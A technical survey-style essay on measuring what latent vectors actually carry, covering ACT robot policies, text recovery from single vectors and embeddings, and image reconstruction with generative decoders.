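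The images and joint positions are side information, and they already determine much of the chunk. When the robot acts on its own, there is no demonstrated chunk to encode, so ACT drops the encoder and sets z to zero, the mean of the latent prior. The decoder then receives information only from the images and joint positions. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*, which covers a popular version of ACT, lists the latent as a policy input that is zero at inference.

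### The published drop and the re-runs

Zhao and colleagues trained ACT with and without the encoder on two simulated tasks, handing over a cube and inserting a peg into a socket. With human demonstrations, average success fell from 35.3% to 2% when they removed the encoder. With demonstrations from a computer program, removing it made almost no difference. They attributed this to the program's lack of variation.

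One would expect this pattern if the latent captured human variation. But nobody had independently reproduced it, according to Kang, and the original paper doesn't give the training length or the number of training runs behind it. The paper's first author also wrote online in September 2023 that the VAE part "might not matter much".

Kang first ran the original code for the 10,000 training steps given in its instructions, using images that had gone through lossy video compression. Average success was 26.0% with the encoder and 45.2% without it. Kang trained each policy three times from different random starting points (seeds), and the worst run without the encoder beat the best run with it. The advantage of removing the encoder disappeared on the original, uncompressed images. The table gives the encoder's effect on average success across both tasks, calculated before rounding.

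| Comparison, human demonstrations | Seed pairs | Effect of the encoder (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Not reported | +33.3 | Not reported |
| 10,000 steps, compressed images | 3 | −19.1 | Not reported |
| 100,000 steps, compressed images | 3 | −2.7 | Not reported |
| 10,000 steps, original images | 10 | +3.3 | −7.0 to +13.6 |
| 100,000 steps, original images | 3 | +3.9 | −3.7 to +11.5 |

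The ten-pair interval rules out a gain of 33 points under those settings, but the encoder could still help or hurt by several points. All these tests took place in simulation.

Kang also looked for choices that might have produced the published drop, such as the rule for deciding which saved copy of a policy to evaluate. The original code picks the copy with the lowest validation loss, which includes the KL penalty only if there is an encoder. The penalty has a weight of 10, while the reconstruction error is about 0.090, so a KL of 0.009 nats counts as much as the reconstruction error. On the cube task after 10,000 steps, evaluating the selected copy instead of the final one lowered success by 20 points with the encoder and by 2 points without it.

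That would make an encoder look worse, the opposite of the published result. In Kang's implementation, however, selection widened the encoder's lead from 6.2 to 10.4 points. Changing the training length could also reverse which policy did better. Average success without the encoder did not fall close to 2% in any setting, and the original result remains unexplained.

### What a success rate leaves open

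Even if the re-runs had confirmed the drop, they would not have shown that the latent carried information. Both policies act with z = 0, a constant that carries no information, so any difference in success must come from how the encoder changed the decoder's weights during training.

Even an uninformative latent could affect what the policy learns, because it acts as a random input during training. Kang tested this on the cube task by giving the decoder standard normal noise in place of the encoder's output. After 100,000 steps, success was 74.0% with noise, 74.4% with the encoder and 74.2% with neither. The differences were smaller than the variation between seeds.

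Other results are also mixed. *PAC-ACT* (2026), which continues ACT's training with reinforcement learning, favours removing the latent, but two public notes that Kang cites report a benefit from the encoder, each using a single seed. Success rates can help someone decide whether to keep the encoder, which contains about a fifth of the original model's parameters. Finding out what the latent carries requires examining reconstruction during training, when the encoder is running.

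### Measuring the latent directly

Kang's main measure is the z-advantage. It compares two reconstruction errors from the same trained decoder on the same inputs, E_sample with latents drawn from the encoder's distribution and E_zero with z set to zero:

z-advantage = (E_zero − E_sample) / E_zero × 100%.

A z-advantage of 20% means the encoder's latents reduce the error by a fifth. Repeated measurements differ by a few tenths of a percentage point.

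Kang trained one model on human demonstrations of the cube task at each of five KL weights from 0.001 to 10. Every z-advantage was close to zero, and no latent dimension was active. At the smallest weight, the KL was 0.0021 nats, or 0.0030 bits. The KL is an upper limit on the mutual information, so each latent there carried on average at most about 1/330 of the information in a fair coin flip.

Kang then ran a similar check on six models trained with the original code and images at the default weight. Replacing the latents with zeros, or with latents from other chunks, changed the validation error by less than 1%, a tolerance set in advance. Both replacements tend to exaggerate what a latent contributes, so such a small change is good evidence that these decoders ignore the latent. The tiny KL in the other implementation suggests that the latent carried almost no information anyway.

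A faulty test could also return zero every time, so Kang looked for cases where the latent should help. On PushT, a simulated task of pushing an object across a flat surface, a model with a KL weight of 0.01 had two active dimensions and a z-advantage of 14.4%. On the cube task, removing the KL penalty raised the z-advantage to 84%. The measure can therefore detect a useful latent, even on the cube task, where it had previously found nothing.

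However, the 84% may overstate the latent's contribution. Without a penalty, nothing keeps the encoder's latents near zero, so the decoder may not have been trained on latents near zero, which would inflate E_zero.

### The price of a nat

Collapse is unsurprising at the default weight, because even a latent that eliminated all reconstruction error would lower the total loss only if its KL stayed below 0.009 nats.

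The weight is so high in effect because ACT averages the error over 1,400 numbers but sums the KL over the latent's dimensions. To compare it with an ordinary VAE, suppose the decoder's errors follow a Laplace distribution with scale b, for which the log loss is the absolute error divided by b, plus a constant. The ordinary loss is then

D + R = (1,400/b) × mean absolute error + KL + constant.

Multiplying by b/1,400 gives ACT's loss with β = b/1,400. A weight of 10 corresponds to b = 14,000, but the actual errors average about 0.09. This is an extreme version of the problem that Lucas and colleagues found in Gaussian decoders that assume too much noise. Setting b to 0.09 would give a weight of about 0.00006.

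The calculation is rough because it treats the 1,400 errors as independent, even though a robot's movements are smooth. Still, it suggests that the smallest positive weight Kang tried on the human demonstrations, 0.001, was about 16 times the weight in an ordinary VAE with matching noise. Those experiments show that ACT's latent is empty over a wide range of settings, but not that human demonstrations contain nothing worth encoding.

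The penalty on information in the latent also can't be the whole explanation. At a weight of 0.001, removing the entire error would offset the penalty on 90 nats, but the model used 0.0021 nats. Kang lists sampling noise and a difference in how fast the encoder and decoder learn as other possible causes.

### Active but useless, useful but not style

Free bits let each latent dimension have some KL without a penalty. Larger allowances activated up to all 32 dimensions at the default weight, but the z-advantage stayed near zero.

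This can happen because of side information. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, use a version of the KL's split into information and mismatch that allows for side information:

average KL = I(A;Z|S) + average mismatch with the latent prior.

Here A is the actions and S is everything the decoder observes. The mismatch is measured separately for each observation, so a latent that only copied the joint positions would count entirely as mismatch. Its dimensions would be active because they would change as the robot moved, but the decoder already has the joint positions. Kang did not determine whether the 32 dimensions held such a copy.

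To test whether the latent that did improve reconstruction had captured style, Kang fitted probes (small predictive models) to the latent means of the cube model trained without a KL penalty. Kang scored the probes on demonstrations not used for fitting, using R², the fraction of variance explained.

The probes could predict properties of the chunk itself, with an R² of 0.61 for its mean speed and 0.50 for its mean squared jerk, a measure of how abruptly the acceleration changes. Their best R² for the timing, speed, smoothness and path length of the whole demonstration was 0.002. More flexible probes on a model trained for longer did no better.

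It makes sense that the latent describes the next 100 actions rather than the demonstrator's overall manner, because the encoder produces a new latent for every chunk and the loss depends only on how well the decoder rebuilds that chunk. But there were only 50 demonstrations, so the style probes had few independent examples to learn from. The 0.61 is also hard to interpret because Kang does not report a baseline for how well the joint positions alone predict speed. An arm's position often shows which stage of the task it has reached, and arms probably move faster at some stages than others.

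### When the observation leaves a choice

A latent is most useful when one observation allows several distinct courses of action. Datres and colleagues proved that reproducing a choice among K equally likely options takes at least ln K nats. For two options that is 0.69 nats, which would add 6.9 to the loss at ACT's default weight. They conclude that this weight probably yields policies with a single course of action per observation, though they tested the argument on other VAE policies and did not train ACT.

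They also estimated how often such choices arise. In five sets of simulated robot demonstrations, the average number of distinct options per observation was between 1.005 and 1.231, so a policy would lose little there if its latent were empty. PushT had one of the lowest estimates, so the latent that helped in Kang's PushT test probably described variations on one way of pushing.

A real robot could grasp tissue in two ways. A policy without a latent averaged the two and never succeeded. One latent-variable policy used only one of the two grasps and still succeeded 85% of the time, so a policy can work well without reproducing the full range of demonstrations.

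Kang built a similar choice into the cube task. A coin flip decided whether a programmed robot would hand over the cube high or low, and the images and joint positions did not at first reveal which. The encoder could infer the height from the demonstrated actions, so the latent should have been useful for chunks that started early in the task.

At KL weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 10, the latent gave little reconstruction benefit and had no active dimensions. Yet a classifier given the means of the encoder's distribution identified the handover height 57–73% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The decoder receives random draws around those means, and the noise can hide small differences between them. Someone who probed only the means would have concluded that the latent encoded the handover height, even though the decoder got almost no use from it.

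With no KL penalty, the classifier was right every time and the z-advantage for early chunks was 72%. The z-advantage could also be high with small positive weights, ranging across three seeds from 0.2% to 70.7% at a weight of 0.0001 and from 75.8% to 83.3% at 0.00001. The benefit appears near the weight that the Laplace calculation gives, but that calculation used the error on human demonstrations, and the agreement may be a coincidence.

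The policies trained at 0.00001 still succeeded less often than matching policies with no encoder. A likely reason is that their decoders had learned to depend on the latent, which ACT sets to zero when the robot acts. In the model trained without a penalty, setting z to zero multiplied the error on early chunks by 3.6.

If a robot has to make a particular choice in use, the information for that choice must come from an input that is still available then. *SAM2Grasp* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained ACT to pick up any one of three to six cubes and pass it to the other arm. ACT succeeded in 47.3% of 400 simulated trials without the VAE and 50.8% with it, a difference of about one standard error. Drawing a box around the target cube in the camera image raised success to 81.0%.

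## Text recovered from a single vector

The earlier words of a text narrow down the next word. After "The capital of France is", a language model can predict "Paris" without a latent. A text decoder built from a pretrained language model therefore has a strong decoder prior.

To measure what a vector m adds, one can compute the log loss of the whole text with and without it:

gain = Σ −log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁…tᵢ₋₁) − Σ −log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁…tᵢ₋₁, m).

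Each sum is the text's total cross-entropy under the model, in bits. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, and the cross-entropy averages 3 bits per token without the vector and 0.4 bits with it. The total falls from 300 bits to 40, so the gain is 260 bits.

If the vectors come from an encoder, the average gain over many texts is the mutual information plus the decoder's excess loss without the vector, minus its excess loss with it. Excess loss is the part of the loss due to wrong probabilities. The gain can therefore be larger or smaller than the mutual information. For example, a model whose predictions suit ordinary prose has a high loss on recipes. A constant vector that shifts its predictions towards recipes lowers the loss on every recipe, although the vector carries no information about which recipe is being decoded.

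### Scores that hide the difference

Token accuracy is the share of tokens for which the decoder's most probable guess is right, so it changes only when the top guess does. It stays the same if the vector raises the probability of the right token from 0.6 to 0.99, a gain of 0.7 bits. It also stays the same if the vector raises the probability of a correct but rare surname from one in a million to 0.4 while another name has 0.5, a gain of 18.6 bits.

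*ReconSpan* (Li, 2026) tested SONAR, an autoencoder that turns a sentence into 1,024 numbers and back, on 500 Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens each. The BLEU score was 0.67 out of 1, but only 0.8% of the passages came back exactly. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many short word sequences in the output also occur in the original, so a stock phrase counts as much as an equally long run of names and numbers.

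Many evaluations also feed the decoder the correct earlier tokens, a practice called teacher forcing. This inflates accuracy because those tokens supply content. A name that appears in the first sentence is easy to predict in the third, whether or not the latent holds it. Teacher forcing also keeps mistakes from affecting later predictions, since the decoder continues from the correct token even after predicting a wrong one.

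The cross-entropy gain leaves out what the earlier tokens supply, because both sums use the same earlier tokens. But it doesn't show whether the decoder could write the text without being given the correct earlier tokens. At 99% accuracy with teacher forcing, the decoder guesses about 16 tokens wrong in a text of 1,568, and when it writes freely, any of these errors can cause more errors later in the text. If the decoder always picks its most probable token, only 100% accuracy with teacher forcing guarantees an exact copy.

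### How much one vector can hold

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much text a language model can recover from one vector. They placed a trainable vector in front of a text, kept the model's weights fixed, and adjusted the vector until the model predicted the text as well as possible. They optimised a separate vector for each text, without using an encoder.

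Their main measures are decoding capacity and information gain. Decoding capacity is the longest text that the model predicts with more than 99% accuracy under teacher forcing, and information gain is how much the vector reduces total cross-entropy. They also report token gain, which is how many more tokens the model predicts correctly with the vector than without it.

The experiments used three kinds of text. The first was books from Project Gutenberg, which were probably in the models' training data. The second was fan fiction, which could not have been in that data because it appeared online after the models were released. The third was words drawn at random from a list of 100,000, so that knowledge of grammar and meaning would not help.

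| Model | Books, tokens | Fan fiction, tokens | Random words, tokens | Books, bits | Fan fiction, bits | Random words, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 80 | 65 | 396 | 378 | 501 |
| Pythia-410M | 96 | 96 | 72 | 431 | 430 | 630 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 192 | 139 | 793 | 777 | 1,108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,214 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 | 3,355 | 3,383 |
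| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,769 | 4,541 |

The token columns give decoding capacity and the bit columns give average information gain. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough to reconstruct 1,568 tokens of a book but only 792 tokens of random words. The vector held nearly the same number of bits in both cases, and the model's knowledge of English accounts for most of the difference in length.

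Books and fan fiction gave almost identical results, so memorised books can't explain the capacity. With the largest model, the token gain for books was 1,094, well below the decoding capacity of 1,568. Kuratov and colleagues attribute the gap to tokens that the model predicts without help from the vector. The gap is only a rough count of those tokens, because the two measures don't always refer to texts of the same length. For Pythia-410M on random words, the token gain is slightly larger than the decoding capacity.

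Each model had a fairly sharp limit on the number of bits one vector could supply. If the model needed fewer bits than this to encode a text without the vector, it could reproduce the text almost perfectly with the vector. For texts that needed more bits, the vector reduced the number needed by about that limit. Capacity grew nearly in proportion to the number of vectors. With 16 vectors, Llama-3.2-1B could decode 7,168 tokens, or 448 per vector.

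The Pythia models fit the pattern less well, since they gained 26–46% more bits on random words than on books. One reason may be that the baseline model assigns low probability to lists of unrelated words, so part of the gain may come from making such lists more probable in general. Optimising a constant vector on many lists would show how large that part is.

Even these vectors were far from full. A vector in Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits in total, and the 2,120 bits gained on books are 6.5% of that. Kuratov and colleagues get 22% by counting tokens instead, dividing the gain of 426 tokens by a theoretical maximum of 1,931. That maximum assumes 17 bits per token, but the tokens gained averaged about 5 bits each.

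### Capacity is not content

An optimised vector shows how much a vector can hold, but not how much a trained encoder puts there. The optimisation started with the target text and could search for any vector that made this particular model produce it. An encoder has to compute its vector directly, for texts it has never seen, and often for a purpose other than reconstruction. Kuratov and colleagues note that existing encoders rarely compress more than about ten tokens into a vector without loss.

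Li's results with a trained encoder are consistent with this. The encoder produces 1,024 numbers, and a decoder with 130 million parameters writes the text from them without seeing the true tokens. It reproduced 70% of 8-token passages exactly, 45% of 16-token passages, 2% of 32-token passages and none of the 64-token passages. The optimised vectors for Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, were enough to reproduce 80 tokens, but that test allowed a few errors and used teacher forcing.

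The cramming experiments therefore don't show that an activation inside Llama-3.1-8B holds the previous 1,568 tokens. Finding out what it does hold requires measuring the gain from vectors that the model itself computed.

### Recovering text from search embeddings

Text embeddings are a useful case because they aren't designed for reconstruction. Developers train the encoders to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors, which search systems use to find related texts. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) showed that an embedding can still determine the exact wording of a short text.

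Vec2Text first guesses a text from the embedding. It then repeatedly embeds its guess, compares the new embedding with the target, and revises the guess. It recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, while a decoder with one attempt did poorly. As with the searches for GPT-2's prompts, the score depends on the amount of searching as well as on the vector. The comparison also makes the result easier to trust, because a fluent guess with the wrong content usually has a different embedding.

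A replication, *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), largely confirmed the results. It found that Vec2Text could recover even password-like strings, but its success depended strongly on text length. Adding noise to the embeddings or quantising them made recovery harder. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) builds on the original code to attack commercial embedding models.

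### Names, passwords and memorised text

At 3 bits per token, a 32-token text takes 96 bits to encode. A decoder sampling from its prior alone would produce that exact text about once in 2⁹⁶ attempts. Recovering most such texts exactly is therefore strong evidence that the embedding holds nearly all the information the decoder lacks, provided the texts were not already stored in the decoder's weights.

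The latent could need far fewer bits if the test passages were also in the training data. If a decoder had memorised a million passages and was tested on them, the latent would need only 20 bits to pick out the right one. The decoder could then reproduce all 32 tokens, including any names, and the exact-match score would be 100% with 20 bits in the latent instead of 96.

The cross-entropy gain reveals this only if the baseline has memorised the same passages. Without the latent, the decoder that memorised them would need about 20 bits to specify one, so the gain could not be much more than that. If the baseline were a general language model, the gain would appear to be 96 bits. Tests on texts newer than the decoder, such as the fan fiction, avoid the problem more directly.

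How strongly a recovered name shows that content came from the latent depends on how hard the name was to guess. Morris and colleagues recovered full names from clinical notes, and people often cite recovered names as proof of the latent's contribution. A surname shared by one person in 10,000 carries about 13 bits of information when it first appears, if nothing else in the text hints at it, while "Obama" after "Barack" carries almost none. A name can also become easy to guess if the decoder's training data included other notes about the same patient.

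Random strings are better evidence. A password of 12 random digits and upper- or lowercase letters takes about 71 bits to encode, and knowledge of language doesn't reduce that. Unless the password was in the training data or the side information, a decoder that reproduces it must have got it from the latent vector.

For ordinary names, one can change the name in the input, encode the text again and check whether the output changes to match. If it reliably does so for names chosen at random, the information must have passed through the latent, even if the decoder had memorised the original text. This shows only where the name came from, and the same output could still contain a confabulation (a fluent claim that the input does not support), such as an invented diagnosis for the right patient.

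### Hiding more of the text

Side information is easier to control in a decoder that fills in gaps. *DiLaDiff* (Lemercier, Geffner and colleagues, 2026) starts from a masked diffusion language model, which predicts a text's hidden tokens from the visible ones. The paper adds an encoder that reads the whole text and gives the decoder a sequence of latent vectors. The share of hidden tokens, called the masking ratio, determines how much side information the decoder has.

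The table compares versions of the system on texts of 1,024 tokens. Recovery is the share of hidden tokens that the decoder predicts correctly, averaged over masking ratios. The loss is an upper bound, calculated from the published perplexities.

| Latent vectors | Training | Tokens recovered | Loss per token, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 45.2% | 4.9 bits |
| 128 | Mild regularisation | 61.0% | 1.7 bits |
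| 512 | Mild regularisation | 75.2% | 1.2 bits |
| 512 | Strong regularisation | 69.4% | 1.7 bits |
| 512 | Strong, but latent replaced by noise less often | 92.2% | 0.3 bits |

Without any latents, the model recovers almost half of the hidden tokens, so a recovery rate of 61% alone would not show how much the latents contribute. With 128 vectors, the loss falls by about two-thirds, while recovery rises by only 16 points. Two of the versions have the same loss to within rounding but differ by 8 points in recovery. These losses correspond to the distortion in a VAE and don't include the bits needed to encode the latent.

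The averages also hide the effect of the masking ratio. Lemercier and colleagues' plot of the results by ratio shows that the decoder with latents still reconstructed the text reasonably well when little or none of it was visible, while the model without latents did not. The latent therefore adds most when the decoder has little side information.

Lemercier and colleagues compared two trained models, rather than one decoder with and without its latents. They initialised the decoder that uses latents from the model without them, then trained it further. They could also have tested this decoder with random noise in place of its latents, since it had often received such noise during training.

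The last two rows of the table show how much the content of the latent depends on training. Replacing the latent with noise less often during training raised recovery from 69.4% to 92.2%. But the system must also invent new latents to generate new texts, and this became much harder. A score for how closely generated text resembles human text fell from 0.82 to 0.21 out of 1. Lemercier and colleagues chose the version that reconstructs less accurately.

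A small distance between a generated latent and a real one also doesn't guarantee readable text. In *When Latent Geometry Is Not Enough*, Zhang (2026) used a decoder that predicts all tokens at once, without seeing earlier ones. Generated latents could point in nearly the same direction as real ones and still decode into repetitive text. A decoder that sees the earlier words might have hidden such errors by continuing fluently.

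### Information that a reader can't reach

ReconSpan shows how the same stored text can be available to one decoder but not to another. Its encoder produces a vector at every token, and its decoder reconstructs the text backwards from that token until it makes a mistake. The text it got right becomes one chunk, and the system keeps one vector for it. Li then trained separate language models, called readers, to continue texts or answer questions directly from these vectors.

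The table gives the percentage of correct answers from a reader based on Llama-3-8B that was not trained on the tasks. In the shuffled-latent test, Li gave this reader the vectors from another example. In the last two columns, an ordinary Llama-3-8B received either the original text or the text that ReconSpan's decoder recovered.

| Task | Right vectors | Shuffled vectors | Original text | Decoded text |
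|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of four news topics | 74.3 | 24.5 | 72.6 | 73.0 |
| Predict the last word of a passage | 10.0 | 5.5 | 75.8 | 72.5 |
| Answer a question from ten documents | 17.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 | 33.0 |

The reader could identify the topic as well as a model with the full text. It answered 17% of the questions correctly, but did just as well with the wrong vectors, so those answers must have come from the questions themselves and what the reader already knew. The test had only 100 questions, so it could have missed a small benefit from the right vectors.

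The last column shows that the missing details were recoverable, since ReconSpan's own decoder could turn vectors into text that supported almost as many correct answers as the original. For this test, Li encoded each chunk separately, whereas the reader's vectors also depended on the text before the chunk, so the two decoders did not receive exactly the same vectors. Training the reader on the last-word task doubled its score to 20.1%, compared with 6.2% with shuffled vectors, which suggests that the ordinary reader had not used all the information it could have.

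None of this showed in how fluently the reader wrote. Another language model gave the reader's continuations a perplexity of 11.8 and the human ones 12.0 (lower values mean more predictable text). The reader's continuations kept the topic and style of the original but often lost its exact content.

### Decoding text that does not exist yet

*ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) tries to decode what a language model will write next, whereas other decoders describe the model's activations in words. It uses activations from Llama-3.2-3B at the break between two paragraphs. One method copies the activations into the same model with an otherwise blank prompt and lets it write. The other uses a trained linear map to convert the activations into a SONAR vector for the next paragraph, which SONAR's decoder then turns into text.

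They scored each decoded paragraph by the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the real paragraph, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. The copied activations scored 0.43 and the linear map 0.55. A blank prompt scored 0.20, and a prompt with the first five tokens of the real paragraph scored 0.50. Even when the model wrote the paragraph again with all the earlier text available, it scored only 0.82.

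The blank prompt is a suitable baseline for the copied activations, since both use the same untrained procedure. It is too weak a baseline for the linear map, which learned during training what these paragraphs are usually like. Running the map on activations from another text would show how much of the 0.55 comes from what it learned about typical paragraphs.

A language model grader found that 76% of the linear map's paragraphs had a subject related to the original's, compared with 43% for the copied activations. But only 3% of the linear map's paragraphs shared some supporting facts with the original, compared with 15% for the copied activations and 17% for the five-token prompt. The linear map therefore mostly recovered the subject, and SONAR's decoder wrote a plausible paragraph about it.

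Decoded text can match the next paragraph's subject even if the activation held no plan, because consecutive paragraphs are usually about the same thing. Pochinkov and colleagues tested this on another model, Gemma-2-9B, with 20 pairs of paragraphs on different topics. Text decoded from the break between paragraphs had an average similarity of 0.48 to the second topic, compared with 0.12 for text decoded from earlier tokens, so the decoder was not just continuing the first topic. But if the prompt had already named the second topic, as it did in a related experiment, the activation may have held only that instruction, not the content of the next paragraph.

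## Images and shapes rebuilt by decoders that know what images look like

Text decoded from a single vector often kept the subject but invented the details. Image decoders can do the same, and the invented details are harder to notice because a made-up patch of grass looks as realistic as the original.

Researchers first rebuilt images from latents to find out what image-recognition networks retain. In feature inversion, they take the vector of features a network computed from a photograph and look for an image that produces the same vector. Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi did this in 2015 by adjusting an image's pixels step by step until its features matched. A recognition network discards much of its input, so a huge number of images match, and many look like noise. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore added a hand-set image prior, a penalty on patterns that rarely occur in photographs,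 such as abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox instead trained a decoder to produce the image in one pass. Such a decoder learns its prior from photographs, so it can add fur or foliage where a penalty on abrupt changes can only smooth the image. But as *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent, 2021) points out, the version Dosovitskiy and Brox published in 2016 returned a single image for each feature vector. A single image can't show how much the other images that match the same vector differ from it.

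### The average image and the sampled image

A trained decoder's output depends on its training loss. Suppose the latent leaves a pixel equally likely to be black (0) or white (1). A decoder minimises squared error by outputting grey (0.5), for an average squared error of 0.25. In general, the best output under this loss is E[X|Z], the average of all images consistent with the latent, weighted by their probability. This average looks blurred wherever those images differ. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) demonstrates the effect on noisy images of handwritten digits, where the estimate with the lowest squared error is a blurry shape that resembles no digit in the dataset.

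A generative decoder draws one image at random from those consistent with the latent. Its pixel is either black or white, so the picture is sharp, but the pixel is wrong half the time, and the average squared error doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. The same doubling occurs for any pixel that has variance v once the latent is known, because the average image has an error of v and an independent draw adds its own variance of v.

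A decoder can also avoid blur by returning the single most probable image. In Blau and Michaeli's experiment, one picture in eleven was blank. The blanks were all identical, while the handwritten digits all differed, so a blank was by far the most probable individual picture. As the noise increased, the most probable image was increasingly often a blank. Such a decoder returns the same output whenever it has little information about the input.

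Blur shows where the latent doesn't determine the details, although a poorly trained decoder can also cause it. A sampled image looks equally convincing everywhere, so its appearance doesn't show which details the decoder filled in.

### Realism at a rate of zero

Blau and Michaeli distinguish distortion, the average difference between each output and its own original, from perceptual quality. Perceptual quality depends on how closely the outputs as a group follow the distribution of real images, whatever their originals were. Suppose an ideal observer has to say whether a picture is real or came from the decoder, with even odds. The observer is right with probability

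½ + ½ d_TV.

Here d_TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no images in common.

The ten-position example shows how much the two measures can differ. A decoder without a latent gets its best score, 86%, by always writing 1 in the eight biased positions and guessing the two coins. Real inputs have 1s in all eight of those positions only 66% of the time, so an ideal observer would correctly judge whether a string is real or decoded 67% of the time. If the decoder instead draws every position from the learned probabilities, its score falls to 82.4%, but the observer can do no better than chance. These outputs are perfectly realistic even though the decoder has no information about the input.

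The same is true of images. If a decoder samples correctly from p(x|z), its outputs over all latents have the distribution

Σ p(z) p(x|z) = p(x),

which is the distribution of real images. This holds for any encoder, including one that gives every image the same latent. Perfect realism is therefore compatible with any amount of information in the latent, including none. Blau and Michaeli's own extreme case is a method that returns random photographs unrelated to the originals.

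They also proved that realism and accuracy conflict whenever the decoder's input doesn't fully determine the original. Let P(D) be the smallest possible distance between the distributions of outputs and real images when the average distortion may not exceed D:

P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂) subject to E[Δ(X,X̂)] ≤ D.

Near this limit, reducing the distortion makes the outputs less realistic. This holds for every distortion measure Δ, so a better measure can't eliminate the tradeoff. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) adds that the severity of the tradeoff depends on the measures chosen for distortion and realism.

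*An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes a later extension that also limits the rate. It defines the lowest distortion possible when the output shares at most R bits with the input and meets a given standard of realism. At R = 0, a decoder that outputs random photographs still meets the strictest standard, and only the distortion shows that it received no information about the input.

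The most common realism score for images, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), also never compares an output with its own original. It summarises each of two sets of images by the mean and covariance of features from a recognition network, then measures the distance between the summaries (lower is better). In a shuffled-latent test, the decoder would produce the same pictures in a different order, so the FID would not change.

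### An image in sixteen bits

Image tokenizers with generative decoders make this practical. A tokenizer turns an image into a sequence of discrete codes, or tokens, which another network can learn to generate one at a time. *FlexTok* (Bachmann, Allardice and colleagues, 2025) represents a 256 × 256 pixel image with anywhere from 1 to 256 tokens. Each token is one of 64,000 codes, so it holds at most log₂ 64,000 = 15.97 bits. One token takes about 2 bytes and 256 tokens take about 511, compared with 196,608 bytes for the uncompressed image.

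In training, Bachmann and colleagues removed a random number of tokens from the end of each sequence. The encoder learned to put the broadest content first, and the decoder learned to work with short sequences. Cutting off tokens at test time is a cleaner intervention than setting an ordinary latent to zero, because the decoder was trained on shortened sequences.

The decoder is a rectified flow model, a close relative of a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image over many small steps. During training it receives the tokens together with a mixture of the true image and noise,

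(1 − t) × image + t × noise,

and learns to predict the difference between the noise and the image. (The "image" here is a compressed version from a separate autoencoder, which later restores the pixels.) When t is small, the mixture shows most of the true image. It is side information, much like the correct earlier words that a text decoder receives in training, so a low average training loss doesn't show that the tokens matter. To reconstruct an image from tokens alone, the decoder starts from pure noise and this side information disappears.

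Even with one token, the decoder produces a plausible picture of roughly the right kind of thing, such as a grey bird or a mountain scene. One token holds about 16 bits, which would be enough to name one of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, and pick one of 64 variants within it. That is too little to specify the feathers, so they must come from the decoder prior. In Bachmann and colleagues' examples, fewer than 16 tokens (255 bits) captured most of the content and layout, but the position and clothing of each person in a group took more.

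Adding tokens brought the reconstructions closer to the originals. Larger networks greatly improved FID but mattered less for pixel error and for DreamSim, a learned measure of how similar two images look. All the networks had the same limit of 16 bits per token, so a better decoder prior probably accounts for much of the gain in realism.

The images also stayed realistic when a separate network generated the tokens, with an FID below 2 for sequences of 8 to 128 tokens (about 128 to 2,044 bits). These were new images with no originals to match, so the result shows that the decoder can produce realistic images from a short sequence, but not how faithfully it reconstructs. A fair comparison for reconstruction would report both FID and similarity to the original for each number of tokens, and include a decoder given no tokens.

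Earlier tokenizers that use a short sequence, such as TiTok, produce visibly worse images at high compression. FlexTok's images stay plausible, which is better for generating pictures, but a viewer can't tell from the picture how much the encoder discarded.

Much the same applies to the autoencoders behind many current image generators. The blog post *Generative modelling in latent space* explains that these autoencoders are often trained with an adversarial loss, in which a second network tries to tell reconstructions from real images. This rewards realistic output even where the decoder can't reproduce the original. A photograph of a dog in a field and its reconstruction may look identical side by side, but switching between them in place often reveals that much of the grass is different. This may be acceptable for compression, since few people care about individual blades of grass, but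 it is a problem when someone treats the reconstructed grass as evidence of what the latent contains.

### Drawing many images from one latent

Makhzani decoded the same latent several times with fresh noise to see which details of invented house numbers changed. This check also works for larger images. Bordes and colleagues applied it to large recognition networks, with a diffusion model as the decoder.

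Most of the encoders that Bordes and colleagues studied were self-supervised. They were trained without labels to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same photograph, such as cropped or recoloured ones, and many researchers believed that these changes did not affect the resulting vectors. For each encoder, the team trained a separate decoder on its vectors of 2,048 numbers and generated several images from the vector of one photograph.

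The samples had the same pose, size and background colours as the original, so the vectors had kept this information. The encoders lost much of it later, in the projector, the part of the network where the training loss applies and which users normally discard. Samples from projector vectors varied far more, and a simple classifier was also about 10 percentage points less accurate at identifying the object from these vectors. Samples from a network trained with labels kept the object but varied in background.

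Repeated sampling alone can't show how much information the latent holds about a detail A, such as whether a kitchen has a tap. That information is H(A) − H(A|Z), and sampling estimates only H(A|Z). If every sample shows a tap, H(A|Z) is near zero, but this is strong evidence about the latent only if H(A) is large. If 98% of kitchens have a tap, H(A) is 0.14 bits, and the latent can't hold more than that about the tap on average. If 1% of fridges are yellow and every sample has a yellow fridge, the latent has almost certainly supplied the colour, since two yellow fridges in a row would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring otherwise.

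The missing baseline is how much a detail varies across images decoded from many different latents, or from no latent. If the detail varies as little across those images as it does across repeated decodings of one latent, it came from the decoder's prior. This comparison matters just as much for diffusion decoders driven by brain recordings.

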